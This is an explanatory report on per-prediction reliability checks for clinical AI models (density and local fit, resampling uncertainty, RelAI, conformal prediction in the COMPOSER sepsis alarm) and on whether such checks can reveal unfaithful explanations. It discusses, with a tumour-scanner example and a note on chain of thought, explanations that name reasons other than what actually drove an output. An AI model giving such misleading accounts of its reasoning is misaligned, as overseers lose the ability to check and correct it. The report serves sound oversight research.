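# Can per-prediction reliability estimates show when an AI system's explanation should not be trusted?

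## What a reliability estimate measures and what an explanation claims

A reliability estimate is the estimated chance that a single prediction by an AI system is correct. Researchers in clinical prediction developed these estimates because the usual measures of a model, such as its accuracy on a test set, are averages. A model that is correct for 90% of patients may still do badly on patients unlike those in its training data, and a doctor can't tell from the average which patients those are. A hospital can have the system flag any prediction whose reliability estimate falls below a chosen threshold. The flags go to oversight staff, who must decide case by case whether to accept, question or override the system's output.

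Many AI systems also explain each output. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input variable a share of the responsibility for a prediction. It may also be a written rationale or, in a language model, a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Explanations can be wrong too, and staff seldom have a score for them. It would be convenient if a low reliability estimate for a prediction were also a sign of a doubtful explanation.

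### One patient, two questions

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, describe an imaginary patient. A model trained to predict tumours from laboratory tests and MRI images gives this patient a 0.89 probability of having one. The cut-off is 0.5, so the model classifies the patient as positive. A separate check gives that classification a reliability of 0.7. The original example includes no explanation, but suppose the system also listed reasons for the classification: an irregular mass in the liver, a raised blood marker and the patient's age.

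The 0.89 is an estimate about the patient, while the 0.7 is an estimate about the model, specifically how likely its label "positive" is to be right in this case. If the model's probabilities were reliable everywhere, the second number would be redundant, because for a patient with a 0.89 chance of a tumour, the label "positive" would have a 0.89 chance of being right. But a model's own probability can mislead because it reflects the model's biases, as Nicora and colleagues point out. To avoid this problem, one method they describe stores the first probability, adds the new patient to the training data, retrains the model and compares the two results. A large change means that the patient's data contained information the model lacked, so there was little reason to trust the first prediction. Retraining for every patient is often impractical, and other methods instead compare the patient with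 the training data and with the model's record on similar cases.

Neither number measures anything about the listed reasons. Staff therefore have to judge both whether the prediction is right and whether the stated reasons produced it. Nicora and colleagues accept that an explanation can help people understand how a model classifies, and can sometimes expose an artefact of training, but they argue that it cannot by itself establish whether a single prediction is reliable. The question here is the reverse, whether the estimated reliability of a prediction can show when its explanation should not be trusted.

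Clinicians have some reason to conflate reliability estimates with explanations. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which grows when a system's output is readable and fits clinical reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the system performs well. Kelly argues that intrinsic trust gets clinicians to engage with a system, and that extrinsic trust should decide whether a hospital deploys it. But an explanation that fits clinical reasoning will earn intrinsic trust whether or not it is true.

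### Right or wrong, faithful or unfaithful

An explanation is faithful when it describes what produced the output. Right and wrong predictions can each have faithful or unfaithful explanations, which gives four combinations. The tumour case can illustrate all four if the hospital sends most suspected cancers to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of every image, and the model has learned to use the mark.

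| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | The patient has a tumour. The mass on the scan drove the prediction, and the explanation names the mass. | The patient has a tumour. The scanner's mark drove the prediction, but the explanation names the mass. |
| Wrong prediction | The patient has a harmless cyst. The model took the cyst for a tumour, and the explanation points to the cyst. | The patient has a harmless cyst. The scanner's mark drove the prediction, but the explanation points to the cyst. |

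The doctor's screen looks the same whether a case is in the left column or the right, so staff cannot sort the cases by reading more carefully.

A faithful explanation is especially useful when the prediction is wrong. The radiologist looks where the explanation points, sees a cyst and overrides the model. If she had learned to dismiss the explanation whenever a prediction was flagged, she would have missed the best evidence of the mistake. When the prediction is right but the explanation is unfaithful, even a perfect reliability estimate would raise no flag. The staff would go on believing that the model reads masses until the hospital replaced the scanner and the model began to make errors.

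Plausibility and stability are easy to confuse with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible when a reader finds it convincing. "Irregular mass in the liver" is plausible in all four cells of the table. Most doctors would find "mark in the corner of the image" absurd, even though it would be the faithful explanation in the right-hand column. An explanation is stable when it stays much the same after a slight change to the input. A system that printed the same three reasons for every patient would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. If a tiny change to the input sharply changes how the model behaves, a faithful explanation has to change too.

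The confusion persists partly because some of the three properties are much harder to measure than others. Researchers can test stability by rerunning the explanation on slightly altered inputs, and plausibility by asking readers. To test faithfulness, they need evidence about what happened inside the model, or at least experiments in which they remove a supposed reason and check whether the output changes. Finding that explanations are unstable is useful, since staff can hardly act on reasons that change with the last decimal of a blood test, but it does not by itself show that the explanations are unfaithful.

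### From a flag to a doubtful explanation

Suppose an overseer sees a prediction flagged as unreliable and concludes that its explanation is probably unreliable too. This inference depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false even if the other is true. The first is that flagged predictions are wrong more often than the rest. The second is that explanations for wrong predictions are less reliable than explanations for right ones.

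Even when both hold, a reliability flag may be a weak guide to unfaithful explanations. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 predictions and flags 200 of them as unreliable. Of the flagged predictions, 80 are wrong (40%), compared with 80 of the 800 unflagged ones (10%). Suppose that explanations are unfaithful for half of the wrong predictions and 30% of the right ones. Then 76 of the 200 flagged predictions have unfaithful explanations (40 wrong and 36 right, or 38%), as do 256 of the 800 unflagged ones (40 wrong and 216 right, or 32%). Flagged predictions are four times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, but their explanations are only six percentage points more likely to be unfaithful. More than three quarters of the unfaithful explanations (256 of 332) accompany unflagged predictions.

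The six points are no accident of the figures chosen. If a flag carries no information about the explanation except through whether the prediction is right, then

A reliability estimate measures how likely a prediction is to be right, while an explanation claims to describe how the system reached that prediction. Suppose we flag predictions with low reliability estimates, and that among right predictions, and separately among wrong ones, the flag is unrelated to whether the explanation is faithful. Then P(unfaithful | flag) − P(unfaithful | no flag) = [P(wrong | flag) − P(wrong | no flag)] × [P(unfaithful | wrong) − P(unfaithful | right)]. If explanations are unfaithful equally often for right and wrong predictions, the second factor is zero, and the flag doesn't help identify unfaithful explanations, however well it identifies wrong predictions.

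In the example, the product is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Both factors are differences between probabilities, so neither can exceed 1, and their product cannot exceed the smaller one. If explanations are equally faithful for wrong and right predictions, the product is zero however good the flag is.

The formula's assumption may be false, because whatever makes a prediction doubtful might disturb the explanation directly, whether or not the prediction is wrong. This might happen for a patient close to the model's cut-off, or far from anything in its training data. The flag could then perform better than the formula allows, but only a study that compares the reliability estimates with the explanations themselves can show whether it does.

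### Measuring how well a score works

The usual measure of a score's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the task is to catch errors, the positive cases are the wrong predictions, and a good reliability estimate is lower for them than for right ones. If two wrong predictions have estimates of 0.3 and 0.6, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, there are six ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one. The wrong prediction has the lower estimate in every pair except 0.6 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

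What an AUROC measures depends on what counts as a positive case. An AUROC of 0.85 for predicting death in intensive care measures how well a model separates patients who die from patients who survive. It is not evidence that a reliability estimate can identify the model's mistakes. Even an AUROC for identifying mistakes is not evidence that the same estimate can identify unfaithful explanations.

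The AUROC describes a whole ranking. To flag individual predictions, someone must choose a threshold, and two simpler measures then apply. Sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions that the flag catches, which in the example of 1,000 predictions is 80 of 160, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, which is 80 of 200, or 40%. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose the same flag, which catches half the errors and falsely flags one right prediction in seven, is applied to a better model that makes only 16 mistakes in 1,000. It will catch 8 errors and raise about 141 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 5%. Staff who see 17 or 18 false alarms for each real error may well stop checking flagged predictions.

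Flags also let a hospital trade errors against workload. In the example, 16% of all predictions are wrong. If doctors take over the 200 flagged cases, the system keeps 80% of the cases, and its error rate on those falls to 10%. A stricter threshold might flag 500 cases and catch 130 of the errors, which would lower the system's error rate to 6% but leave doctors with half the cases. The error rate on the cases a system keeps therefore means little unless we also know what share it keeps. The right comparison is with a useless score, which sets cases aside at random and leaves the error rate at 16% however many it removes.

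Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.9 have the tumour. A calibrated model can still be useless. If 16% of a population has the disease, a model that gave every patient a probability of 0.16 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC. (Weather forecasters call calibration "reliability", but this report uses the word differently.) Kelly treats calibration as the foundation of a system's reliability because it lets users know when to rely on the system's confidence. But calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and it can break down on out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike the training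 data. Nicora and colleagues note that a model's own probabilities become untrustworthy in such cases, which is when staff most need a warning.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned and is highest where training data are sparse.

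*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with CRASH, a tool that predicts how patients will fare after a traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval reflects how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had used another sample of patients from the same population. An interval from 0.081 to 0.891 around a similar estimate would give a doctor reason to question whether the model was useful for that patient. Most clinical models report only the estimate, without an interval. In a simulation that Riley and colleagues reproduce, models built on small samples gave the same individual risks that ranged over almost the whole scale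 from 0 to 1. The spread is also wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics, whom the development data represent poorly.

Now suppose the developers had unlimited data and established that the risk for such patients is exactly 0.59. The epistemic uncertainty would be gone, but nobody could yet tell whether this patient would be among the 59 in 100 who do badly, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A model that labelled all such patients "unfavourable" would be wrong 41% of the time, yet its explanations could be faithful every time.

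Errors that come from noise give little reason to doubt a model's explanation, but errors that come from ignorance give somewhat more, because a model that is extrapolating may be responding to features that only happened to matter in its training data. Researchers can try to measure the two sources separately, for example by training several models and studying how they disagree. But Nicora and colleagues observe that machine learning work does not usually distinguish them, so staff often cannot tell which source is responsible for a low reliability estimate.

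### What the rules ask of oversight staff

The EU's AI Act requires that staff be able to judge the output of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, a system must reach its users in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the habit of over-relying on a machine), interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. *Article 26* requires hospitals and other deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of device law might remove medical devices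 from the Act. In the United States, the FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Tools for urgent decisions do not meet this condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The tumour model would be regulated in any case because it analyses medical images. The guidance also recommends that software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected input data, which is close to a flag. But clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation only if the reasons on the screen are the real ones, and Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to test whether they are.

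## Intensive-care mortality: comparing a patient with the training data

An alert for unexpected input data, like the one the FDA recommends, needs a rule for what counts as unexpected. Nicora and colleagues tried one on a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Their density check tests whether a patient resembles the people in the training data. They also use a local-fit check, which tests whether the model was accurate on the training patients most like this one, because a patient can resemble the training data and still belong to a group for which the model predicts poorly.

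*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) traces both ideas to a 1992 paper by Leonard, Kramer and Ungar in a chemical engineering journal. Other methods use the model's own probabilities or conformal prediction, which returns a range of possible answers. Nicora and colleagues wanted checks that would work with any classifier and would not rely on the classifier's own confidence.

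### Scoring an invented patient

The density check takes the variables one at a time. For each variable it records which training patients lie at the borders of their class (those who survived or those who died), and then it counts how many of the new patient's values fall outside. If the model uses *m* variables and *m*ₓ of the patient's values are outside, then

density score = 1 − *m*ₓ / *m*.

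Suppose a model uses ten variables to assess a 93-year-old woman. Nobody in the training data was older than 89 or had a creatinine level (a sign of kidney trouble) as high as hers. Her other eight values are within the range of the training data, so her score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.7.

For the local-fit check, the system finds the 20 training patients nearest to her and measures the model's accuracy on them. The model was right about 13, or 65%. If the hospital requires 75%, the prediction for her fails this check. A prediction has to pass both checks, so the system flags this one.

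To choose the density-score threshold, Nicora and colleagues tried a range of values on a separate validation set and kept the one that best separated right predictions from wrong ones. They set the local-fit threshold by hand, at 75% accuracy in their simulation.

The density check looks at each variable separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. A height of 195 cm and a weight of 40 kg may each be within the borders even though no training patient had both. The local-fit check can miss errors on the less common outcome. Suppose 17 of the woman's 20 nearest patients survived, and the model predicted survival for all 20. Its local accuracy is 85%, so she passes the check, although the model missed all three deaths. In any ward where most patients survive, plain accuracy makes a model that always predicts survival look better than it is. The method allows a hospital to replace accuracy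 with a measure that penalises missed deaths.

### A simulation, and a model trained only on men

Nicora and colleagues first tried the checks on 6,000 artificial cases with two variables and two classes. They trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, on about 800 of these cases. For the test, they moved cases of the rarer class away from where that class lay in the training data. They compared the checks with another warning sign, the forest's uncertainty, computed from its trees' predictions.

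The forest separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.86 on cases that passed the density and local-fit checks, and 0.64 on cases that failed. When the forest's own uncertainty set the flag, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.72, so that flag barely separated good predictions from bad ones. It did worst on the shifted cases, where it flagged an area where the forest was mostly right and passed most of the misclassified cases. Such errors can pass when trees grown from the same data agree on a wrong prediction.

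This advantage did not hold up well in a similar simulation. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tested both flags again to compare them with a newer method. The forest's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 0.78 on cases that passed the 2022 checks and 0.73 on the rest. With the uncertainty flag, the figures were 0.77 and 0.71, a slightly wider gap. Because the two simulations were similar but gave different results, they are weak evidence about which flag is better.

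The test on real patients used MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised intensive-care records. Nicora and colleagues trained a random forest only on men, to imitate a hospital whose data leave out part of the population, and then tested it on 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. The forest predicted death poorly, identifying 31 of the 478 test patients who died. Its accuracy was 85%, but predicting that every patient would survive would have been right for 2,688 patients, one fewer than the forest.

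| Test patients | Survived, as predicted | Died, as predicted | Survived, predicted to die | Died, predicted to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,166 | 2,658 | 31 | 30 | 447 |
| 1,424 marked reliable by density and local fit | 1,416 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,139 marked reliable by the forest's own uncertainty | 2,010 | 0 | 0 | 129 |

As a way of catching errors, the pair of checks did remarkably well. The forest was wrong about 15% of all the patients. Density and local fit kept 45% of the patients, with no errors among them. The uncertainty flag kept 68%, with an error rate of 6%. (The published counts for the flagged patients fall ten missed deaths short of the total. Even if all ten belonged in the reliable group, its error rate would be only 0.7%.)

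Only eight of the 1,424 remaining patients died, so the checks had set aside about 98% of the deaths. The invented 93-year-old suggests that this happened because the forest usually missed deaths where many similar patients had died, which made its local accuracy low, but was right to predict survival where hardly anyone had. The "reliable" region was probably, for the most part, a region of low mortality. Identifying it could still help a busy ward, since doctors might spend less time on the 1,416 survivors in it and more on other patients. But eight correctly predicted deaths are too few to show that the forest had learned much about which patients die. A faithful explanation of many of its predictions might amount to little more than the fact that most patients survive.

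The checks did not respond strongly to the absence of women from the training data either. They flagged 56% of the women and 53% of the men, while the uncertainty flag marked 34% and 30%. The forest did only slightly worse on women than on new men, so there may not have been much to detect. The scoring rule also limits how much the density check can respond to sex. In a model with 40 variables, including sex, a woman would lose only 1/40 of her density score because the training data contained no women.

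### Refitting the model on different patients

A reliability estimate can also be based, like the CRASH interval, on how far a patient's prediction would have moved if the developers had happened to collect different data. The classical way to estimate this is the bootstrap. The developers draw *n* patients at random with replacement from the *n* in the training data, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the model on this sample and repeat the procedure, often hundreds of times. If a patient's prediction hardly changes between refits, it doesn't depend much on which patients happened to be in the data.

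Refitting is expensive, and the developers must plan for it when they train the model. Schulam and Saria devised a shortcut for models that are already finished, which they call resampling uncertainty estimation. It uses two things from inside the model. One is the gradient for each training case, which measures how that case pulls on the model's parameters. The other is the curvature of the training loss, which measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. To imitate one bootstrap sample, the algorithm counts how many times each case was drawn and estimates the refitted parameters as

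θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹L(w − 1),

where θ stands for the original parameters, L for the gradients, H for the curvature and w for the counts. A case drawn exactly once has w − 1 = 0 and changes nothing. The algorithm repeats this for many samples, makes a prediction with each set of parameters, and uses the spread of the predictions as its uncertainty score.

Schulam and Saria also show that, with enough data and a standard kind of loss, the square of this score is roughly a weighted sum of the model's squared errors on the training cases, with the largest weights on the cases most similar to the new one. The score therefore measures a form of local fit. It also measures a form of density, because it tends to be lower in directions where the training data constrain the parameters tightly. Similarity here depends on how patients affect the model, so two patients with very different features can still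 count as similar, which ordinary distance would miss.

They tested the method on eight public data sets, none of them clinical, on subjects such as house prices, concrete and yachts. The task was to detect predictions that were off by more than a given amount. On most of the data sets, resampling beat three other methods, including a density score that used ordinary distance. But on power-plant data, no method reached an AUROC of 0.56. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the matrix that the method must invert grows with the square of the number of parameters. They suggested approximations for large networks but did not test them.

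Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, turn the same kind of spread into a number that a patient might understand. Suppose we had *N* patients exactly like the 93-year-old and simply counted how many died. If her true risk is *p*, the variance of that observed death rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Her effective sample size is the *N* at which this variance equals the variance of the model's prediction, so

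N = p(1 − p) / variance of the prediction.

If her predicted risk is 0.30 and the refitted predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10, then N = 0.21/0.01 = 21, so the prediction is about as reliable as a death rate observed in 21 similar patients. With a standard deviation of 0.02, N would be 525.

To estimate the variance, Thomassen and colleagues simulate new outcomes from the fitted model and refit it 200 times. They suggest saving a stripped-down copy of each refitted model, so that a hospital can compute a new patient's effective sample size without holding the original data. They applied the method to 23,034 American heart-attack patients, using five types of model to predict death within 30 days. All five performed almost equally well on patients from other countries, with AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.83, but their effective sample sizes differed widely. The median was 2,532 for logistic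 regression, 353 for XGBoost (another method that combines decision trees), 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest, the type of model that Nicora and colleagues used. Even with logistic regression, the lowest value for any patient was 12.

A typical random-forest prediction in this study was therefore about as stable as an average over four people, even though the data set held more than 20,000. This equivalent number of people measures only stability. Thomassen and colleagues checked their estimates of it against simulations with known answers, but did not test whether patients with low numbers received wrong predictions more often. Calculating it also requires assuming that the model is correct, and the result depends on which patients the model treats as similar. The researchers imagine a patient who is told that her prediction rests on a certain number of people of similar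 age and health, and who asks, "but were any of them women?" If the model ignores sex, the number doesn't show whether any were.

### RelAI and multiple sclerosis

The 2022 checks compare each new patient with the training data, which a hospital may be unable to share for privacy reasons. RelAI, the newer method in the 2024 rerun, no longer needs the data after setup. For the density check, developers train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs patient records. It learns to do this for records like those in the training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar patient. For local fit, the developers create artificial patients by adding noise to real ones and label each as reliable or unreliable according to the model's accuracy on the nearest real patients. They then train a second classifier to predict the label. The hospital receives only the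 autoencoder and this classifier, which can be a neural network or a simpler model.

On the simulation, the forest's balanced accuracy was 0.86 on cases that passed RelAI's check and 0.68 on those that failed, a much wider gap than with the older methods. RelAI flagged 78% of the shifted cases.

Peracchio and colleagues then studied patients with multiple sclerosis at a hospital in Pavia. The model predicted whether a patient's disability would worsen past a set level. They trained it only on patients who had waited 500 days or less for a diagnosis, and tested it on 202 patients, of whom 165 had waited longer. To make the test harder, they hid the length of the wait from both the model and the autoencoder, so the density check had to recognise the unfamiliar patients from their other characteristics.

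The check only partly succeeded. It passed 62 patients as "reliable" and flagged 140. The median wait was 870 days among those who passed and 1,476 among those flagged, a statistically significant difference. But three quarters of the patients who passed had waited at least 563 days, longer than anyone in the training data, so most of them were patients the check was supposed to flag. At most about 16 of the 62 can have been familiar patients, so the check must also have flagged more than half of the 37 familiar patients in the test.

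The model did poorly on the test patients as a whole but considerably better on the 62. The journal version (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025, in *RelAI*) also reports higher accuracy on predictions marked reliable. So the flag was somewhat useful for finding errors, even though it sorted patients only loosely by how long they had waited.

The check also flagged some groups more often than others. It passed 46% of patients from towns but only 14% from rural areas and 10% from cities, and it flagged all five patients who were not white. Peracchio and colleagues see this as a possible way to detect unfairness, since it may reveal groups that the training data represent poorly. The system would also decline to help people in those groups most often.

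*End-User Confidence in Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictions Applied to Biomedical Data* (Peracchio and Nicora, 2025) describes a related method that computes confidence scores in advance and stores them in a compact table, so the user needs neither the training data nor the model. A lookup takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. The results agree closely with those of earlier methods, so they would presumably share those methods' mistakes.

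### Five methods on the same hospital data

Researchers usually test their own method on their own data, which makes it hard to tell which method works best. *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on the records of one private hospital in Indonesia. A logistic regression used blood tests, age and sex to predict whether each patient received inpatient or outpatient care, and it was right 73% of the time. The researchers repeated the comparison ten times, each with a different random set of 442 test patients.

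Two of the methods group the training patients into clusters and give a higher score to a new patient who falls in a large cluster. A distance method counts nearby patients of the predicted class. The interpretable confidence measure (ICM) weighs neighbours whose cases support the prediction against those whose cases contradict it. The fifth method, which combines density with local fit, multiplies three fractions. Suppose six training patients lie within a certain distance of the new patient, where the method's expected number is nine. Five of the six received the care that the model predicts for the new patient, and the model predicts that care for all six. The score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 6/6, or about 0.56.

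Each method sorts predictions into ten bands by score. For predictions of outpatient care, the more common kind, the average results were as follows.

| Method | Error rate, lowest band | Error rate, highest band | Predictions in highest band, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 30% | 24% | 25 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 28% | 26% | 63 |
| Distance | 33% | 21% | 127 |
| ICM | 36% | – | 0 |
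| Density and local fit | 39% | 8% | 25 |

Similarity to the training data was, by itself, a weak indicator of whether a prediction was correct. The distance method gave its top score to 127 predictions, and more than a fifth of them were wrong, because many similar patients in these data received different care. With ICM, the error rate fell steadily as scores rose, but almost no prediction scored above 0.5. Only the combination of density and local fit produced a usable group of predictions with a low error rate, and that group was small. Its top two bands together held about 70 of the 442 predictions, with an error rate of roughly 13%. Predictions of inpatient care reached the top band about once per run, too rarely to judge their reliability.

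The best band had an 8% error rate, compared with no errors on MIMIC-III, and the 8% figure is probably a better indication of what a hospital should expect. The benchmark did not include Nicora and colleagues' border method, so it supports combining the two principles more than it supports their particular scoring method. In *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, Correia (2025) extended the comparison to cardiovascular deaths and daily hospital admissions, and again found that methods combining both principles generally did better.

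### What the checks need, and what they cannot see

None of these studies scored an explanation. Nicora and colleagues hold that an explanation cannot show whether a single prediction is reliable, and they recommend pairing it with a reliability estimate. The explanation would relate a patient's values to the prediction, and the reliability estimate would show whether the patient was similar to those in the model's training data.

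Density and local fit also cannot assess an explanation, at least not directly. They use patients' data and the model's record of right and wrong answers, but nothing about how the model reached those answers. If two tumour models made identical predictions for every patient, one using the mass on the scan and the other using the scanner's mark, they would receive identical scores. Resampling uncertainty estimation uses the model's internals, so it might treat the two differently, but Schulam and Saria tested it only on wrong predictions. The density check can faithfully explain its own flags, for example by showing a doctor that the 93-year-old's age and creatinine were outside the training data, but this doesn't explain why the model predicts that she will live or die.

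Applying these checks to other AI systems requires the training data, or a substitute built from it beforehand, such as an autoencoder or a set of refitted models. It also requires a meaningful measure of distance between cases, which is hard to define even for blood tests. In the Indonesian data, Correia and colleagues defined "near" so that a typical patient had 9 neighbours, but a cut-off used in an earlier study would have given 198.

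Local fit also needs known outcomes. A hospital learns which of its patients died, so it can look up how often the model was right about the 20 patients most similar to a new one. To check an explanation the same way, it would need 20 similar cases in which someone had already established whether the explanation was faithful.

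## A hospital sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate"

Nicora and colleagues, and the researchers who built on their checks, worked with stored records, but COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm from the University of California San Diego, runs a similar check on live patients every hour. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses, so sepsis alarms often go off for patients who don't have it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed COMPOSER to reduce these false alarms (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). It returns "indeterminate" instead of a prediction when a patient's data are too unlike its stored cases.

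### Ranking a new patient against stored ones

COMPOSER's check uses conformal prediction, which ranks a new case among stored cases by how unusual it is. Suppose a hospital has stored nine patients. It needs a nonconformity score, a number that rises as a patient becomes less like the others, such as the average distance to them. The nine patients score 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.0. A new patient scores 2.4. Three stored patients score at least that much, so she is the fourth most unusual of the ten, and her p-value is 4/10. The standard formula, as *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives it, amounts to

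p = (number of stored cases at least as unusual as the new one + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of stored cases and the added 1 counts the new case itself. Another new patient scores 4.7, more than all nine, so his p-value is 1/10. If the hospital rejects p-values of 0.1 or less, it accepts her and rejects him.

This procedure comes with a guarantee. If a new patient comes from the same source as the nine, she is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so the chance that she is the most unusual is one in ten. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) proves the general result, that a threshold of ε rejects such a case with probability at most ε. (With nine stored patients, a threshold of 0.05 would never reject anyone. It takes at least 19.)

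The guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, but it requires the new and stored cases to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines this as their joint probability staying the same when their order changes. Exchangeability fails if the stored patients come from one hospital and the new ones from another, or if the stored patients were chosen for a particular trait.

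Even when it holds, the guarantee only limits how often the check rejects familiar patients. It doesn't ensure that the check catches unfamiliar ones. Nor does a p-value of 0.4 mean that a prediction has a 40% chance of being right. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this kind of guarantee "marginal", meaning that it holds on average but not necessarily for every group of patients.

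### COMPOSER's three modules

The first module prepares the data by scaling each vital sign and laboratory result according to its age, so that a fresh reading counts in full and an older one counts for less. With the scaling factor at its initial value, a reading's distance from the average shrinks to 54% of its original size after one day and 24% after two. Training then adjusts the factor for each variable. The scaling is meant to let the network use a reading's age without exploiting how often staff take measurements. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so a network could learn to detect the doctors' worry instead of the illness, much as the imaginary tumour model learned to use the scanner's mark. An encoder, which is a small neural network, then condenses the data into 40 numbers.

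The second module compares those 40 numbers with two stored sets, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients, and computes a p-value for each. If both p-values are 0.05 or less, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate". Otherwise the third module, another small network, produces a risk score between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold sets off the alarm.

Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored cases by limiting how much data a case could lack and how badly the model could have misjudged it. They tried different limits and kept those that scored best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. A new patient therefore has to resemble cases with fairly complete data that the model had assessed well, so the check combines density with local fit.

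But selecting the cases also breaks exchangeability. If the guarantee had held, COMPOSER would have rejected about 5% of familiar cases. Depending on the patient group, it rejected 13.6% to 27.8% of the hourly windows without sepsis and 6.5% to 13.9% of those with sepsis. Those groups included new patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, so a change of hospital can't be the whole reason. COMPOSER's 0.05 is best understood as a setting its developers tuned.

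### A calibration set left unselected

The guarantee came much closer to holding in a model that predicts which sepsis patients will die in hospital. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) stored data from a random sample of 3,349 patients. Their method computes a p-value for each possible outcome and keeps every outcome whose p-value exceeds the threshold. If survival has a p-value of 0.37 and death 0.08, a threshold of 0.10 leaves only survival, so the prediction is firm. A threshold of 0.05 leaves both, and the system flags the patient for clinician review.

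With the threshold at 0.10, the true outcome should be missing from the answer in at most 10% of cases.

| | Patients from the training hospital | Patients from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and right | 2,520 | 5,137 |
| Firm and wrong | 438 | 1,221 |
| Both outcomes kept (flagged) | 1,229 | 4,004 |
| Errors as a share of all patients | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Errors as a share of firm predictions | 14.8% | 19.2% |

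The error rate was close to the 10% target, even in other hospitals, where exchangeability was doubtful. But an answer that includes both outcomes can't be wrong, so the flagged patients lower the rate. For a doctor who acts on firm predictions, the relevant error rate is in the last row of the table. At other hospitals, it is nearly twice the 10% that "90% confidence" suggests.

Yang and colleagues compare their 10.5% error rate with 34.6% for the same model without conformal prediction. This comparison makes conformal prediction look better than it should, because they set the plain model's cut-off so that it would miss no more deaths than the conformal version did. That made the plain model predict death for many survivors. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been wrong for only 16.5% of them.

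The method can also reject both outcomes, which typically means that a patient is unlike the training data. This never happened at the 0.10 threshold, even among 10,362 patients from other hospitals. The nonconformity score came from the model's predicted probability, so an unfamiliar patient could pass if the prediction was confident. COMPOSER compares patients' data instead, so it can reject a patient regardless of what the risk score would have been.

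### Fewer false alarms, but from which module?

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients in the intensive-care units and emergency departments of two American hospital systems. Its AUROC for sepsis was between 0.925 and 0.953. Of more than six million hourly windows, it rejected as indeterminate roughly 20% in non-septic patients and 8% in septic ones. The density and local-fit checks on MIMIC-III had set aside nearly all the deaths, whereas COMPOSER mostly rejected windows from patients without sepsis. This was partly by design, because the two stored sets let the developers control the two rejection rates separately. A median of only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic windows rejected.

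The main comparison was with a plain neural network of similar size. COMPOSER raised 77 to 85% fewer false alarms. These are the results from the hospital system that supplied no training data:

| | Intensive care, plain network | Intensive care, COMPOSER | Emergency, plain network | Emergency, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 29.6 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of non-septic windows without an alarm | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
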